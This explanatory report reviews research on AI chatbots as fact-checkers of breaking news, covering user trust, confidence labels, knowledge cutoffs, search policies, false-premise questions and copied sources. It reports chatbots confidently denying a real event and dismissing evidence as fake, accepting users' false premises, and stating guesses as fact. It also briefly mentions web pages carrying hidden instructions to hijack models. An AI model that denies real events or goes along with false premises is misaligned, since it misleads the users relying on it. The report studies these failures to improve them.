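The experiment does not show that a chatbot's slant is harmless. The two chatbots mostly gave the same verdicts because both were usually right. On true headlines, the left-leaning one was correct 88–91% of the time and the right-leaning one 80–86%. The experiment therefore tested whether people accept mostly correct verdicts from a chatbot whose politics they oppose. They largely do, which helps them when the verdict is right, but it also means that their suspicion of the chatbot's politics is unlikely to protect them from a wrong one.

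### Why an older experiment found no benefit

An earlier experiment had a much less encouraging result. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024) showed 2,159 US participants 40 political headlines, half true and half false. Some participants said whether they believed each headline, and others said whether they would share it. Both groups were split into four conditions. Participants in the control condition saw only the headlines, those in the second also saw fact-checks written by people, those in the third saw fact-checks by ChatGPT 3.5, and those in the fourth could click to see the ChatGPT fact-checks.

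The main measure was discernment, the share of true headlines a person believed minus the share of false ones. Human fact-checks raised it by 18 percentage points. Compulsory ChatGPT fact-checks lowered it by 4.5 points, though this could be due to chance (the 95% interval runs from −10.0 to +0.9). Optional ones left it almost unchanged. Human fact-checks also improved discernment in sharing by 9 points, but ChatGPT fact-checks did not improve it.

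The averages don't show the harm in particular cases. When ChatGPT wrongly called a true headline false, belief in the headline dropped by 12.75 points. When it was unsure about a false headline, belief in the headline rose by about 9 points. These figures come from only four and two headlines, respectively.

The accuracy of the models probably explains much of the difference between the two studies. ChatGPT 3.5, which had no web search, marked 18 of the 20 false headlines as false. Of the 20 true headlines, it marked only three as true and four as false, and gave unsure answers on the other 13. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which reanalysed part of the data, puts the model's accuracy at 52% if unsure answers count as wrong.

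The first experiment by He and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much accuracy matters. For a chatbot that always gives a verdict and is right about a share *p* of true headlines, the average change in trust in those headlines would be

0.93*p* − 0.96(1 − *p*)

which is above zero only when *p* is greater than about 51%. Their chatbots were far above that level. ChatGPT 3.5 was below it, since it was wrong about more true headlines than it was right about.

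Accuracy alone can't explain how much an answer changes users' beliefs, because ChatGPT 3.5 was right about nearly all the false headlines and still didn't significantly reduce belief in them. But the human fact-checks hardly reduced it either, so there may have been little belief to reduce. A yes-or-no question would also miss a reader's shift from mild to strong doubt, which a five-point scale can detect.

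He and colleagues suggest three reasons of their own. Their chatbot was set up for fact-checking and could search the web, their headlines were all recent, and their participants could talk with the chatbot, whereas participants in the earlier study read fixed text. Nobody has tested these differences separately, so it is unknown how much each one matters. The study by DeVerna and colleagues is best read as evidence about a weak fact-checker that people partly believed. That description still fits a current model when its search finds nothing useful, which is common in the first hour of a story.

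### Whether people see AI as impartial

He and colleagues think their results may reflect a tendency to see machines as objective and accurate, which psychologists call the machine heuristic. They cite work by Cloudy, Banks and Bowman in which attributing news to AI made it seem less politically biased. They also cite a study by Horne in which warning labels attributed to AI worked better than labels from other sources on people who distrust news organisations.

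Liao, Lee and colleagues (2026) note in *When an AI Says It Is False* that people might trust an AI fact-checker more because it is good at spotting the telltale features of fake news, or less because they think it lacks the judgement to weigh evidence.

Across many studies, labeling news as written by AI has no consistent effect on how credible people find it or how much they trust it. *When news is "written by artificial intelligence"* systematically reviewed 47 studies, 28 of which reported whether such labels changed the news's credibility. Most found no effect or one that depended on circumstances, such as the topic. Most of the 15 studies that measured trust found the same, though several found that people trusted AI news less. The review covers only news that AI supposedly wrote, and people may judge a chatbot differently when they ask it to settle a question about the news.

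There is little direct evidence on AI fact-checkers. In *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?*, a news feature in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* (JMIR), Glauser (2026) reports that much less is known about public views of AI fact-checking than about views of human fact-checkers. The journal's closest experiment is *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, in which Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026) compared health advice from a nurse, an "AI nurse" and ChatGPT. They concluded that the message and the audience may matter more than the label on the source.

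People give AI middling ratings when researchers ask them directly. *Prior beliefs & automated fact checking* reports two studies in which participants rated AI on its benefit to society, its usefulness for fact-checking and its trustworthiness. The ratings averaged 4.5 out of 7 in one study and 4.6 in the other. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,000 US adults who use chatbots at least monthly. On five-point scales, they rated the answers they had received at 3.4 for accuracy and 2.3 for bias, so on average these regular users see some bias in chatbots.

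#### Personal attacks on X

People might also treat a correction differently when it comes through a chatbot. Caramancion (2026), in *Using Grok to Avoid Personal Attacks While Correcting Misinformation on X*, collected 100 replies that disputed false claims on five subjects, including election denial and vaccines. Users wrote 50 of the corrections in their own words and invoked Grok in the other 50. Within 24 hours, 36 of the 50 human corrections (72%) had drawn at least one personal attack on the poster, compared with none of the Grok corrections.

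The gap is too large to be chance, but it is very little evidence of why it arose. Caramancion counted a reply as a Grok correction even if the user had only asked Grok whether the claim was true. Such a question gives other users less reason to insult the person asking. Users who turn to Grok may also be politer, or may pick calmer threads. An insult aimed at Grok wouldn't count, because the definition covers only attacks on the user. The two kinds of correction could also have drawn different numbers of replies, and more replies mean more chances of an insult.

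The study found no attacks in 50 cases, but the true rate could plausibly be as high as 6%. More importantly, nobody asked the people in these threads whether they believed Grok or thought it fair, so the study is not evidence that people see Grok as impartial. It is a reason to run an experiment that randomly assigns the same correction to appear under a person's name or Grok's.

### What a good flag is worth

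Since users move towards wrong verdicts as well as right ones, a chatbot can help by telling them which answers to check. Suppose a user gets 1,000 answers, 50 of them wrong, and has time to check 100, and that a check always exposes an error. If the user picks 100 at random, they will find about 5 errors and miss about 45. If the model flags 100 answers that contain 40 of the errors, and the user checks those instead, they will miss only 10.

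That gain depends on what the user does with a flag.

| What the user does | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 50 | 0 |
| Checks 100 answers at random | 45 | 0 |
| Checks all 100 flagged answers | 10 | 0 |
| Checks 25 of the flagged answers and accepts the rest | 40 | 0 |
| Disbelieves all 100 flagged answers without checking | 10 | 60 |

The user in the last row rejects as many false answers as the careful checker, but also rejects 60 true ones. A test that counted only the false answers a user accepted would give both users the same score.

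The model must also tell which of its answers are doubtful. If only 5 of the 100 answers it flagged were wrong, the flags would be no better than a random choice. They could even be worse, because users may take an unflagged answer as approved. He and colleagues cite research on warning labels that found a similar "implied truth effect", in which people believed false stories that had no label. In the example, 10 of the 900 unflagged answers are still wrong.

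Users who check an answer about breaking news are less likely to find its errors, because there may be nothing to check it against yet. If so, they have to wait, and a warning that the answer may be wrong helps only if they don't share the claim in the meantime.

### Warnings, links and confidence labels in practice

Most people say they check a chatbot's answers at least sometimes. In the survey by Warren and colleagues, only 39 of 1,000 respondents said they never do, and 14 said they always do. They most often searched online or looked at the sources the chatbot gave. Asking the chatbot how confident it was ranked among the least common methods. About half said they check that something is accurate before passing it on, which is encouraging because it could limit the spread of rumours.

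Users seem to behave less carefully than this, though there are few direct observations. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots and recorded their mouse movements. ChatGPT's references got the most attention, but the students hovered over only about 22% of them and clicked on about 12%. Twelve students are far too few to give a reliable rate, but they were explicitly told to judge accuracy, so ordinary users could well click less. Similarly, in the Reuters Institute's figures on news, fewer than half of users said they often click through.

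Links can raise users' trust in an answer even when users don't check them. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed 4,927 US adults search answers on nine public issues and varied what came with the text. The table compares two of these designs with a plain AI answer. Participants rated their trust on a seven-point scale and spent roughly 50 seconds on each question.

| Added to the AI answer | Change in trust | Change in time per question |
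|---|---|---|
| Source links | +0.09 | +5.9 seconds |
| Colours marking certain and uncertain statements | −0.16 | −5.1 seconds |

The links made people trust the answer slightly more and spend a little longer on it. In some answers, Li and Aral replaced one link with a broken or irrelevant one, but this made no detectable difference to trust. The extra time doesn't seem to have helped participants notice. Developers who add links to a chatbot's verdicts should therefore make sure the links support the claims, because few users will find out if they don't.

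The coloured highlighting had a different drawback. It lowered both trust and the time people spent on the answer, which suggests that they discounted it and moved on. The result may understate how useful highlighting can be, because the highlighted answers had no links for participants to open. Highlighting with a link to the evidence might work better.

Li and Aral also tested the effect of the AI label by showing some participants the same text as an ordinary search result. These participants trusted it only 0.04 points more, a difference that failed one of the study's statistical checks. Explaining how AI search works and what its limitations are did not change average trust either.

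General warnings seem to have little effect on trust unless they are strong. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* reports an experiment with about 600 people in which a disclaimer had no significant effect on trust in AI-generated information. A fuller advance warning, of the kind psychologists call inoculation, did lower trust. However, a warning that lowers trust in every answer doesn't show users which answers to check, and it can lead them to reject correct ones.

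Confidence labels at least apply to a particular answer. Warren and colleagues tested them on 5,151 US adults, each of whom saw a screenshot of one chatbot answer about gardening, maths or medicine. On a five-point scale, people rated the accuracy of answers with a high-confidence label at 3.77 and those with a low-confidence label at 3.62. They also rated correct answers at 3.77 and incorrect ones at 3.62, so the label affected ratings as much as correctness did, and both effects were small.

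Users also interpreted confidence differently. Among eight users whom Warren and colleagues interviewed, some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, others as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the source. One thought high confidence meant the chatbot had already double-checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to. A chatbot that labels its confidence needs to explain what the label describes, for instance that two local reporters at the scene gave the same account.

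Confident mistakes reduce trust more once users discover them. When participants learned whether the answer was right, the type of label no longer affected their ratings, which depended mostly on whether the answer was correct. Warren and colleagues found that trust dropped more sharply when a highly confident answer turned out wrong than when a hesitant answer turned out right. People who ask about breaking news often never get that feedback, because they don't go back to the chatbot after the facts come out.

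Showing evidence inside the answer looks more promising than giving only a link. The interviewees preferred excerpts that show which part of the source supports each claim, and Warren and colleagues cite earlier work in which people engaged more with evidence in drop-down panels. They also cite a study in which highlighting uncertain passages reduced overreliance but made people reject more correct answers. Findings on written explanations also conflict, according to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026).

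Before adopting any of these designs for breaking news, a developer could test it on volunteers who know that some answers will contain errors. The developer would randomly choose who sees the flag or excerpt, and count how many wrong answers people accept, how many right ones they reject and how many sources they open. Some questions should have no established answer yet, so the developer can see whether people wait before they share the claim.

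## Checking the date and the assumptions in the question

Users tend to move towards a chatbot's verdict even when it is wrong, so before giving one, a model should check today's date, whether its training data could cover the event, and whether the question contains a mistake. In January 2026, two leading chatbots failed to do this and denied one of the biggest news stories of the year.

### Denials of real events

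On 3 January 2026, US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026), a CJR article by Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism, reports that *Wired* asked several chatbots about the raid hours later. ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen." Perplexity answered that Maduro was still president "as of late 2025" and that claims to the contrary probably came from misinformation.

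*Wired* called such answers expected behaviour, because the version of ChatGPT it used had a knowledge cutoff of September 2024. The Tow Center disagreed, because ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly when the Center asked it the same question on 5 January. OpenAI was unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the Tow Center blamed inconsistent decisions about when to search. Perplexity gave *Wired* a similar explanation, saying its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud". According to CJR, this led the system to use less computing power on the answer.

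A single repeat two days later is weak evidence, but the two explanations are compatible. The old training data supplied the wrong answer, and without a search, nothing corrected it.

In the EBU's test, which began about a month after Pope Francis died, ChatGPT named him as the current pope. Storyboard18's *Google’s Gemini 3 fell into ‘temporal shock’* (2025) recounts that when the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Gemini 3 in November 2025, a day before its release, it kept answering that the year was 2024. VOI's *Gemini 3 Surprised Now 2025, This Is The Cause* reports that the model described his evidence as fake images and engineered search results. It accepted the date only after he switched on its search tool.

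Products from the same company can differ in how they handle the current date. In *Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future*, a user on Google's developer forum describes using Gemini in a coding tool to convert a website. Gemini treated 2026 as the future and added reference links that led nowhere. The user got several current, working links from the ordinary Gemini website.

### Why a missing memory looks like a false claim

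A language model can't tell the date on its own. The app usually puts the date into the model's hidden instructions, and if it doesn't, the model has to estimate the date from its training text. That estimate tends to be too early because people keep writing about a month for years after it ends. The last months before the training cutoff are therefore thinly covered, and the training text seems to end sooner than it does.

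The training text also describes the world before the cutoff in great detail. A model with a 2024 cutoff was trained on many pages that call Maduro the president and none that report his capture. A claim that he is in US custody therefore resembles the invented stories in its training data more than the true ones.

But the absence of an event from memory counts against it only if memory would have contained it. Bayes' rule makes this precise:

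odds after = odds before × P(no trace | it happened) / P(no trace | it did not happen)

Suppose the odds that a president was captured start out even. If the reported date is two years before the model's training cutoff, there might be a 1% chance that a real capture would leave no trace in the training data. Finding no trace would then cut the odds to about 1 to 100. If the reported date is after the cutoff, the data would contain no trace whether or not the capture happened, so the odds stay even. A model that answers "that didn't happen" in this case is treating the event as if it were dated well before the cutoff.

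#### Uncertain cutoffs

To apply this reasoning, a model needs a rough estimate of its training cutoff. Among the models that Suzgun and colleagues tested in February 2026, the latest documented cutoff was January 2025, and GPT-5's was September 2024. Even a new model can be months out of date at release. GPT-5.2 came out in December 2025 with a cutoff at the end of August.

Stated cutoff dates are also approximate. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that a model's knowledge may run a few months past its stated cutoff, and that some developers, such as Mistral, don't state one for some models. A model can't have learned in training about events after its release date, although later changes to its instructions can add newer facts.

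Developers also describe the cutoff to their models in different ways. According to Suzgun and colleagues, xAI's published instructions for Grok include the line "Your knowledge is continuously updated - no strict knowledge cutoff." Anthropic's instructions for Claude name a cutoff and tell the model to explain that it often can't know about later events. The second approach is safer when a search fails, but the date has to be right. Claude's instructions gave August 2025, while the documented training cutoff for Claude 4.5 Sonnet was January 2025. A model that wrongly treats August as its cutoff may deny something that happened in June.

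Developers can test where a model's memory ends. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) required a model that knew nothing about certain events. For each of 20 events, the study asked the model for the year, any specific facts it could recall, and its confidence from 1 to 5. The model reported no reliable knowledge of eight events, with a confidence of 1, and reliable knowledge of the other 12, with a confidence of 4. The study then gave it 800 false claims about the eight unfamiliar events and asked whether each verdict rested on recalled facts, general knowledge, a resemblance to known conspiracy theories, or nothing reliable.

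A chatbot could use the same categories before answering a question about the news. If it can recall no facts about an event and the claim merely resembles a hoax, it has reason to search but no basis for a verdict. The probe has to be about the event itself, because a model asked who governs Venezuela could recall many facts about Maduro and report high confidence, even though all of those facts predate his capture.

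### What models can answer without searching

To measure how much web search matters, Suzgun and colleagues ran the same models with and without it on the 350 English questions from their two-week test, which were drawn from the BBC's US and Canada service. Leaving aside the older GPT-4o mini, the models answered 89–97% correctly with search and 51–61% without it.

Without search, Grok 4's accuracy fell the most, by 46 percentage points. Its errors rose from 0.8 to 12.2 out of 25 questions a day. GPT-5's accuracy fell the least, by 31 points. Grok had one of the best scores with search, but that score depended almost entirely on the pages it found.

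A score of 51–61% sounds high for events that the models had never seen. Part of it comes from luck, because each question had five options. If a model knows or can work out a share *s* of the answers and guesses blindly on the rest, its accuracy *a* will be

*a* = *s* + 0.2(1 − *s*)

Solving for *s* gives 39% when *a* is 51%, and 51% when *a* is 61%. The models therefore had a real basis for at most about half of the answers, and probably fewer, since they could also rule out unlikely options when guessing. Much of that basis would be background knowledge, because many of the day's stories were new developments in long-running affairs, and a model that knows the people and places involved can often infer the rest.

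This is also why an answer from memory is hard to spot. It may have the right names and institutions and a believable figure. The test forced models to pick an option, so it doesn't measure how often they would have denied that an event happened or answered "I don't know."

Search helped less in Hindi, where it added only 15 points to GPT-5's score. Without search, the model did about as well in Hindi as in English, but its searches often led to the wrong pages.

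An older benchmark, *RealFactBench* (2025), shows a similar pattern. GPT-4o correctly judged 70% of claims from before 2024 but only 49% of claims from 2025 onward. The model's training cutoff may not explain the whole drop, since the newer claims may also have been harder.

### When to search, and what to do if the search fails

The safest policy is to search before answering any question about current events. CJR notes that live search is slow and expensive, so chatbot companies use automated systems, whose workings they don't disclose, to decide which questions need it. Skipping the search saves time and does no harm when the question is about the boiling point of water, but it lowered accuracy by 31–46 points on the same-day questions in Suzgun and colleagues' test.

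A developer who doesn't want a chatbot to search every time could have it search only when the answer might have changed since its training cutoff. This rule covers questions about who holds an office as well as questions that mention today's news. A system may answer "Who is the pope?" from memory because it doesn't sound like a news question.

A model should also never deny a recent event from memory alone. If its draft answer says that something didn't happen, and the event could have come after the cutoff, it should search before replying. This delays a small share of answers and would have caught ChatGPT's denial of the raid. Developers can check whether the rule works by counting how many denials in a sample of conversations were made without a search.

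The search tool may be off, return an error, or find only pages from before the event. The model should then tell the user what it couldn't check and how old its information is. It could say, "My information ends in January 2025 and I couldn't search just now, so I can't tell you whether this happened." Perplexity's answer included a date, "as of late 2025," but still treated the old information as proof of what happened in January 2026.

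A search that works but finds nothing is harder to interpret. The same formula applies, with the search results in place of the training data. Three hours after the capture of a president, a search might have a 95% chance of finding reports of it, so finding none would cut the odds that the claim is true to a twentieth of what they were. Fifteen minutes after the station explosion, the chance of finding a report of a particular injury might be only 20%, so an empty search would leave the odds at four-fifths of their earlier value. An empty search should make the model doubt a claim more when the event is large and reporters have had enough time to cover it.

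### When memory and a page disagree

A model can search, find the right page and still answer from memory. Suzgun and colleagues call this "inference override", and it accounted for 123 of the 1,497 errors in their main test. It made up 21% of Gemini 3 Pro's errors, compared with 6–10% for the other models.

However, Gemini 3 Pro made few errors overall. Its accuracy of 93.7% means about 132 errors in 2,100 questions, roughly 28 of which were overrides. GPT-5 made about 315 errors, of which 6–10%, or 18–31, were overrides. Gemini 3 Pro therefore overrode its evidence about as often as GPT-5, but several times as often as Grok 4 or Gemini 3 Flash, which had similar overall accuracy.

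One of Gemini 3 Pro's published answers shows how a model can fill a gap with its own reasoning. The question was when a town councillor in Tumbler Ridge learned that his wife had survived the school shooting. Gemini found that the lockdown began around 13:20 and lasted "more than two hours", and concluded that he must have heard at about 15:30. He had waited until after 17:00. The estimate was reasonable, but Gemini presented it as fact.

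A model's memory can be a better source than a news article. One question in the test was about the length of the border between India and Bangladesh. The BBC article gave 2,500 miles (about 4,020 km), while the standard figure is 4,096 km. The two figures matched different answer options, and a model that chose the standard one lost the point.

The choice between memory and a page should depend mainly on whether the fact could have changed.

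| What the model finds | What it should do |
|---|---|
| Several recent pages report a change that could have happened since the cutoff | Follow the pages and give their date |
| One recent page reports such a change | Search again, and attribute the claim if nothing else confirms it |
| A page contradicts memory about something that can't change, such as a birthplace | Look for the original record before choosing either |
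| The page is undated or older than the cutoff | Look for a newer page, and don't treat this one as news |

A chatbot that finds a surprising page should search again using different words. It shouldn't reject the page for surprise alone, because important news is often surprising. The page deserves more doubt if other pages from the same day contradict it, or if it describes a huge event that nobody else has reported hours later. Agreement among several pages isn't decisive, because they can all rely on the same weak source.

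Some web pages contain hidden instructions meant to hijack models, which gives developers another reason to make models wary of web pages. A commenter on the forum post *Gemini's hypothetical present* wondered whether training against such attacks makes Gemini too ready to treat the present as unreal. That is only a guess, but developers could check it by comparing how often a model rejects true but surprising pages before and after the training. A model can ignore a page's instructions and still use the page as evidence about the news.

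Models mostly seem to follow clear evidence when they have it. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes an experiment that gave models summaries of articles by the fact-checking site PolitiFact. The best set-up reached a macro F1 score of 0.90, compared with 0.27 without the summaries. This score runs from 0 to 1 and gives each type of verdict equal weight, so a model can't do well by getting only the most common one right. The summaries described finished fact-checks, which made the task much easier than judging a new rumour.

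### Questions that contain a false detail

The error can be in the user's question as well as in the model's memory, because people misremember names, mix up events or repeat claims from misleading posts. A question with such a mistake has a false premise.

Suzgun and colleagues tested how models handle questions that contain errors, using 100 questions per model from four days of their US and Canada set. Gemini 3 Flash rewrote each question to include one subtle error, such as the wrong person, a wrong date or an invented detail. The researchers then added a sixth answer option, such as "Insufficient information to answer" or "None of the above". They did not test Gemini 3 Flash, because it had rewritten the questions, or GPT-4o mini, because it was already much weaker.

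One altered question asked for the birth name of Jesse Jackson Jr. and included the false claim that he had died aged 84. The person who had died was his father, the civil rights leader Jesse Jackson. GPT-5 looked up the son, answered "Jesse Louis Jackson Jr." and cited his Wikipedia page, but didn't mention that he was alive. Another question wrongly attributed a figure of 53% for the progress of Project 2025, a conservative policy plan, to the Heritage Foundation instead of the Center for Progressive Reform.

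The four models scored 88–96% on ordinary questions and 19–70% on the altered ones. The researchers also checked whether each model flagged or corrected the error anywhere in its reasoning. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), a summary by two of the study's authors, gives both results for three of the models, and the full study gives those for GPT-5.

| Model | Chose the right answer | Flagged or corrected the false detail |
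|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 70% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 55% | 80% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 46% | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 19% | 36% |

GPT-5 accepted the false detail in the other 64% of cases. Its accuracy was barely above the 17% expected from guessing and stayed between 12% and 28% on each of the four days.

#### Why noticing the error wasn't enough

Gemini 3 Pro flagged the most false details, but Grok 4 gave the most right answers. The table shows that flagging a false detail often didn't lead to a right answer. Claude flagged 78 errors but got only 46 questions right, so it still chose a wrong option in at least 32 of the cases it flagged. The same subtraction gives at least 25 such cases for Gemini 3 Pro. Grok 4 got at least 11 questions right without flagging anything.

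Suzgun and colleagues think Grok often found the correct facts in its searches even when it didn't notice the error. Another possible reason is that the right answer to the Jackson question was the sixth option, "None of the above". A model could choose it because none of the other options matched its search results, without working out what was wrong with the question.

Pointing out the error in a question may matter more to a real user than the score reflects. The answer "Jesse Jackson Jr. is alive; it was his father who died" tells the user the most important thing, even if the model then gets the birth name wrong. If the model answers only "Jesse Louis Burns", the father's actual birth name, the user gets a correct fact but may still believe that the son is dead.

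GPT-5's answer about Jackson also shows how a search can reinforce a mistake. The model accepted the user's version of events and searched for pages that fitted it. Suzgun and colleagues compare this with sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with users' opinions, but here the model accepted the user's factual claims. One remedy is to check the premise before looking up the answer. GPT-5 would first have searched for whether Jesse Jackson Jr. had died, and only then for his birth name.

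#### How far the results apply

The test used only errors designed to be hard to spot, so the results point to a weakness but don't estimate how often chatbots mislead users. Suzgun and colleagues call the test suggestive. With 100 questions per model, the margins of error are about 8 to 10 points, so Gemini 3 Pro and Claude were effectively tied at noticing errors.

Chatbots did much better in the NPR and NewsGuard test of foreign propaganda. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports that they mostly debunked the falsehoods. That test used false narratives that were already circulating, while the altered questions asked about one thing and included a new error in the background details. A model can probably check a claim the user asks about more easily than a detail the user takes for granted.

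Like the NPR questions, the altered ones all contained falsehoods, so they can't be used to detect a model that rejects premises too readily. Such a model would also have denied Maduro's capture, as Perplexity did. A better test would mix false premises with true but surprising ones and offer the same options for both. A developer who trains a model to challenge false premises should run such a test before and after training, because the training could easily make the model deny more real events.

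### Correcting the user without a lecture

Suppose that at 14:25 a user asks, "Did the bomber who killed twelve people at the station act alone?" The question assumes that there was a bomb, that someone planted it and that twelve people died. At that point, police have confirmed only an explosion.

| Reply | Assessment |
|---|---|
| "Police haven't said whether he had accomplices." | Sounds careful but accepts all three assumptions |
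| "There was no bombing at the station. You may have seen misinformation." | Treats a lack of confirmation as proof that the claim is false |
| "It's important to be careful with unverified claims. Your question contains several assumptions that may be harmful." | Criticises the user and gives no news |
| "Police have confirmed an explosion, but they haven't given a cause or a death toll. It isn't known yet whether anyone planted a bomb." | Corrects the assumptions and answers the question as far as possible |

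The last reply puts the correction in its first sentence and states it as news. Unlike Perplexity's answer about Maduro, it doesn't speculate about where the user got the idea. CJR argues that confident errors like Perplexity's can make people who were right believe that someone has manipulated them.

The model should correct a user's mistake openly when the answer depends on it or when repeating it could hurt someone, as a false report of a death or a false accusation could. It can fix other mistakes without comment. If the user writes that the explosion happened at 14:00 instead of 14:10, for example, the model can just use the right time in its answer.

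Questions can leave assumptions unstated, such as which country's rules apply. Full Fact found that several chatbots gave a single answer to questions where the rules differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. Such an answer could be wrong for where the user lives, even though the question contained nothing false. The model can name the place its answer applies to, or ask where the user lives if that isn't clear.

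A user who disputes a correction may be right. In the personal blog post *Arguing with a gaslighting chatbot*, a user describes convincing ChatGPT of the rise of the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi but not of Maduro's fall. The model should search again when a correction is disputed, especially if the user supplies a link or a date. It should change its answer if it finds new evidence. Otherwise, it should tell the user what it searched for and how recent the results were.

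## Weighing thin, partisan and planted sources

In the first hours of a story, many pages copy one another, and copies don't confirm each other. A propagandist may also have published some of them for chatbots to find. Before a model gives a verdict, it has to determine how many independent sources it has and how reliable each one is.

### Ten pages, two sources

Suppose an explosion damages a port at 03:40, and a claim spreads that a drone caused it. At 06:00 a user asks a chatbot whether this is true, and the chatbot's search returns ten pages that attribute the explosion to a drone. Four are newspaper pages carrying the same news agency story, which cites a post on a messaging app. Two pages from one publisher carry an article based on the agency story, and three more translate or summarise it. The tenth is from a local radio station whose reporter interviewed a crane operator who saw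 the drone. The ten pages contain two sources, the post and the crane operator.

Copying on this scale is common. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, searched 200,000 English news articles from 2017–2019 for near-identical text and matched 18.9% of them to an article from another outlet. The true share is higher, because their sample held only about 28% of the collection and so missed many matching articles. Most groups of copies involved two outlets, but 165 involved more than ten.

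They also examined 150 of the matched pairs. In 52, both outlets had run the same agency story. Another 40 pairs came from outlets with a common owner, 22 from syndication (one outlet licensing another's articles) and 8 from a shared press release. One was an aggregator's reprint, and the other 27 were false matches caused by standard text such as login notices. A reader might recognise an agency story from its credit line, but few people know which newspapers share an owner.

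### Tracing a claim to its first reporter

The model traces a claim by following each page's credits back to someone who could have known the fact directly, such as a witness or an official with access to the port's logs. In the port example, the newspapers credit the agency, the agency credits the post, and the post names no source. Unless the model can confirm that the poster was at the port, nine of the ten pages rest on an anonymous claim.

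Many pages don't credit the original report, so the model also has to compare details. Two articles with the same unusual figure, quotation or spelling mistake probably come from the same source. A reporter who did their own work has usually found something new, such as a second witness.

Metales and colleagues turned this idea into a test. It treats a later article as a copy of an earlier one if fewer than 40% of its names, numbers, dates and quotations are missing from the earlier article. The test caught 91% of articles that a language model had reworded and wrongly flagged one of 100 independent reports. Comparing wording alone caught 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of the 600 articles that three language models had rewritten.

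But the test caught only 17% of articles that journalists had written from a shared source, because journalists tend to add new names and figures. Comparing details therefore works well for detecting machine rewriting, but it can't replace tracing the sources that articles credit.

The model should also open the source that a page names. Huo describes a July 2026 test by NPR and NewsGuard in which Meta AI told researchers that the French magazine *Le Point* had reported that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers were staying in France illegally. *Le Point* had published no such story, and the claim came from a video that imitated the magazine. ChatGPT did better with a question about a petition against Taiwan's president, pointing out that the reported number of signatures seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts.

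If the model can't access the original, for instance because of a paywall, it should count the pages that depend on the original as one source and tell the user that it has seen only second-hand accounts.

### The arithmetic of corroboration

Suppose the model puts the chance of a drone attack at 20% before it reads any reports, which is odds of 1 to 4. Suppose also that a report of a drone is four times as likely to appear if there was a drone as if there wasn't. Each independent report then multiplies the odds by 4:

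odds after *n* independent reports = (0.2/0.8) × 4ⁿ

| Evidence for a drone | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| No reports | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| One report | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Two independent reports | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| Three independent reports | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| Three copies of one post | 1 to 1 | 50% |

The extra copies add no evidence because other sites would have copied the post whether or not it was true. If the model multiplied the odds by 4 for each of the ten pages in its search results, it would get about 262,000 to 1, while the two sources behind those pages support odds of 4 to 1.

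These numbers are rough estimates, and the factor should differ between sources. It should be above 4 for a crane operator who watched the drone arrive, but may be barely above 1 for an anonymous account. Witnesses can also influence each other without copying each other's words. The crane operator might have seen a flash in the sky and called it a drone because he had read the post before he spoke to the reporter.

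#### Reports that share a source but add something

Some reports are only partly independent. Two reporters at the same press briefing both depend on the official who spoke, but each can mishear him separately. If their reports match, the second is further evidence of what he said, but not that he was right.

Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, calculated how much evidence such reports provide. In their model, each report is right 65% of the time, and three reports from one source agree. The three count as one independent report if they are pure copies, and as three if their errors are unrelated. They count as 1.7 with a correlation of 0.3, and as 1.3 with a correlation of 0.6. Applying the same method to the port, where a factor of 4 corresponds to reports that are right 80% of the time, gives a probability of about 70% after three reports with a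 correlation of 0.3.

They also cite an older formula for sources whose errors follow a normal distribution. If the errors of *k* sources have a correlation of ρ, the sources are worth *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, ten sources are worth 1.8 independent ones, and adding more never brings the total above 2. One witness who saw the port from another angle can therefore be worth more than a dozen extra reports from the same briefing.

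Telling a model to count each source once can make its estimates worse. Shao and colleagues tested this instruction on four recent models, in prompts that disclosed how the reports depended on each other. When reports from the same source erred independently, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction in all 744 cases. Their estimates were almost exactly right without it and typically about 21 percentage points off with it. The instruction also hurt Claude Haiku 5.5 when errors were independent, but helped it when the reports were pure copies. An instruction to ignore copies should therefore let the model give partial weight to a report that adds an observation of its own.

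### Whether models count copies as confirmation

In practice, nobody tells a chatbot which pages depend on each other. Metales and colleagues tested models in that situation, using 80 false claims about invented people, which no model could check from memory. The table shows how often each model accepted the claims.

| Model | One report | Three identical copies | Three reports in different words | Three copies, labelled as one source |
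|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 6% | 71% | 34% | 74% |
| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 97% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 100% | 0% |

The two small models, Llama 3.2 and phi4, treated copies as confirmation and ignored the label. Llama seemed to react to the number of outlets, since it accepted none of the claims when all three copies came from the same outlet. Gemini 2.5 Flash already accepted claims from a single report, so copies had little room to raise its acceptance. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rise from 64% to 76% could be chance, but it accepted every claim when the copies varied in wording, as they would if someone used a rewriting tool.

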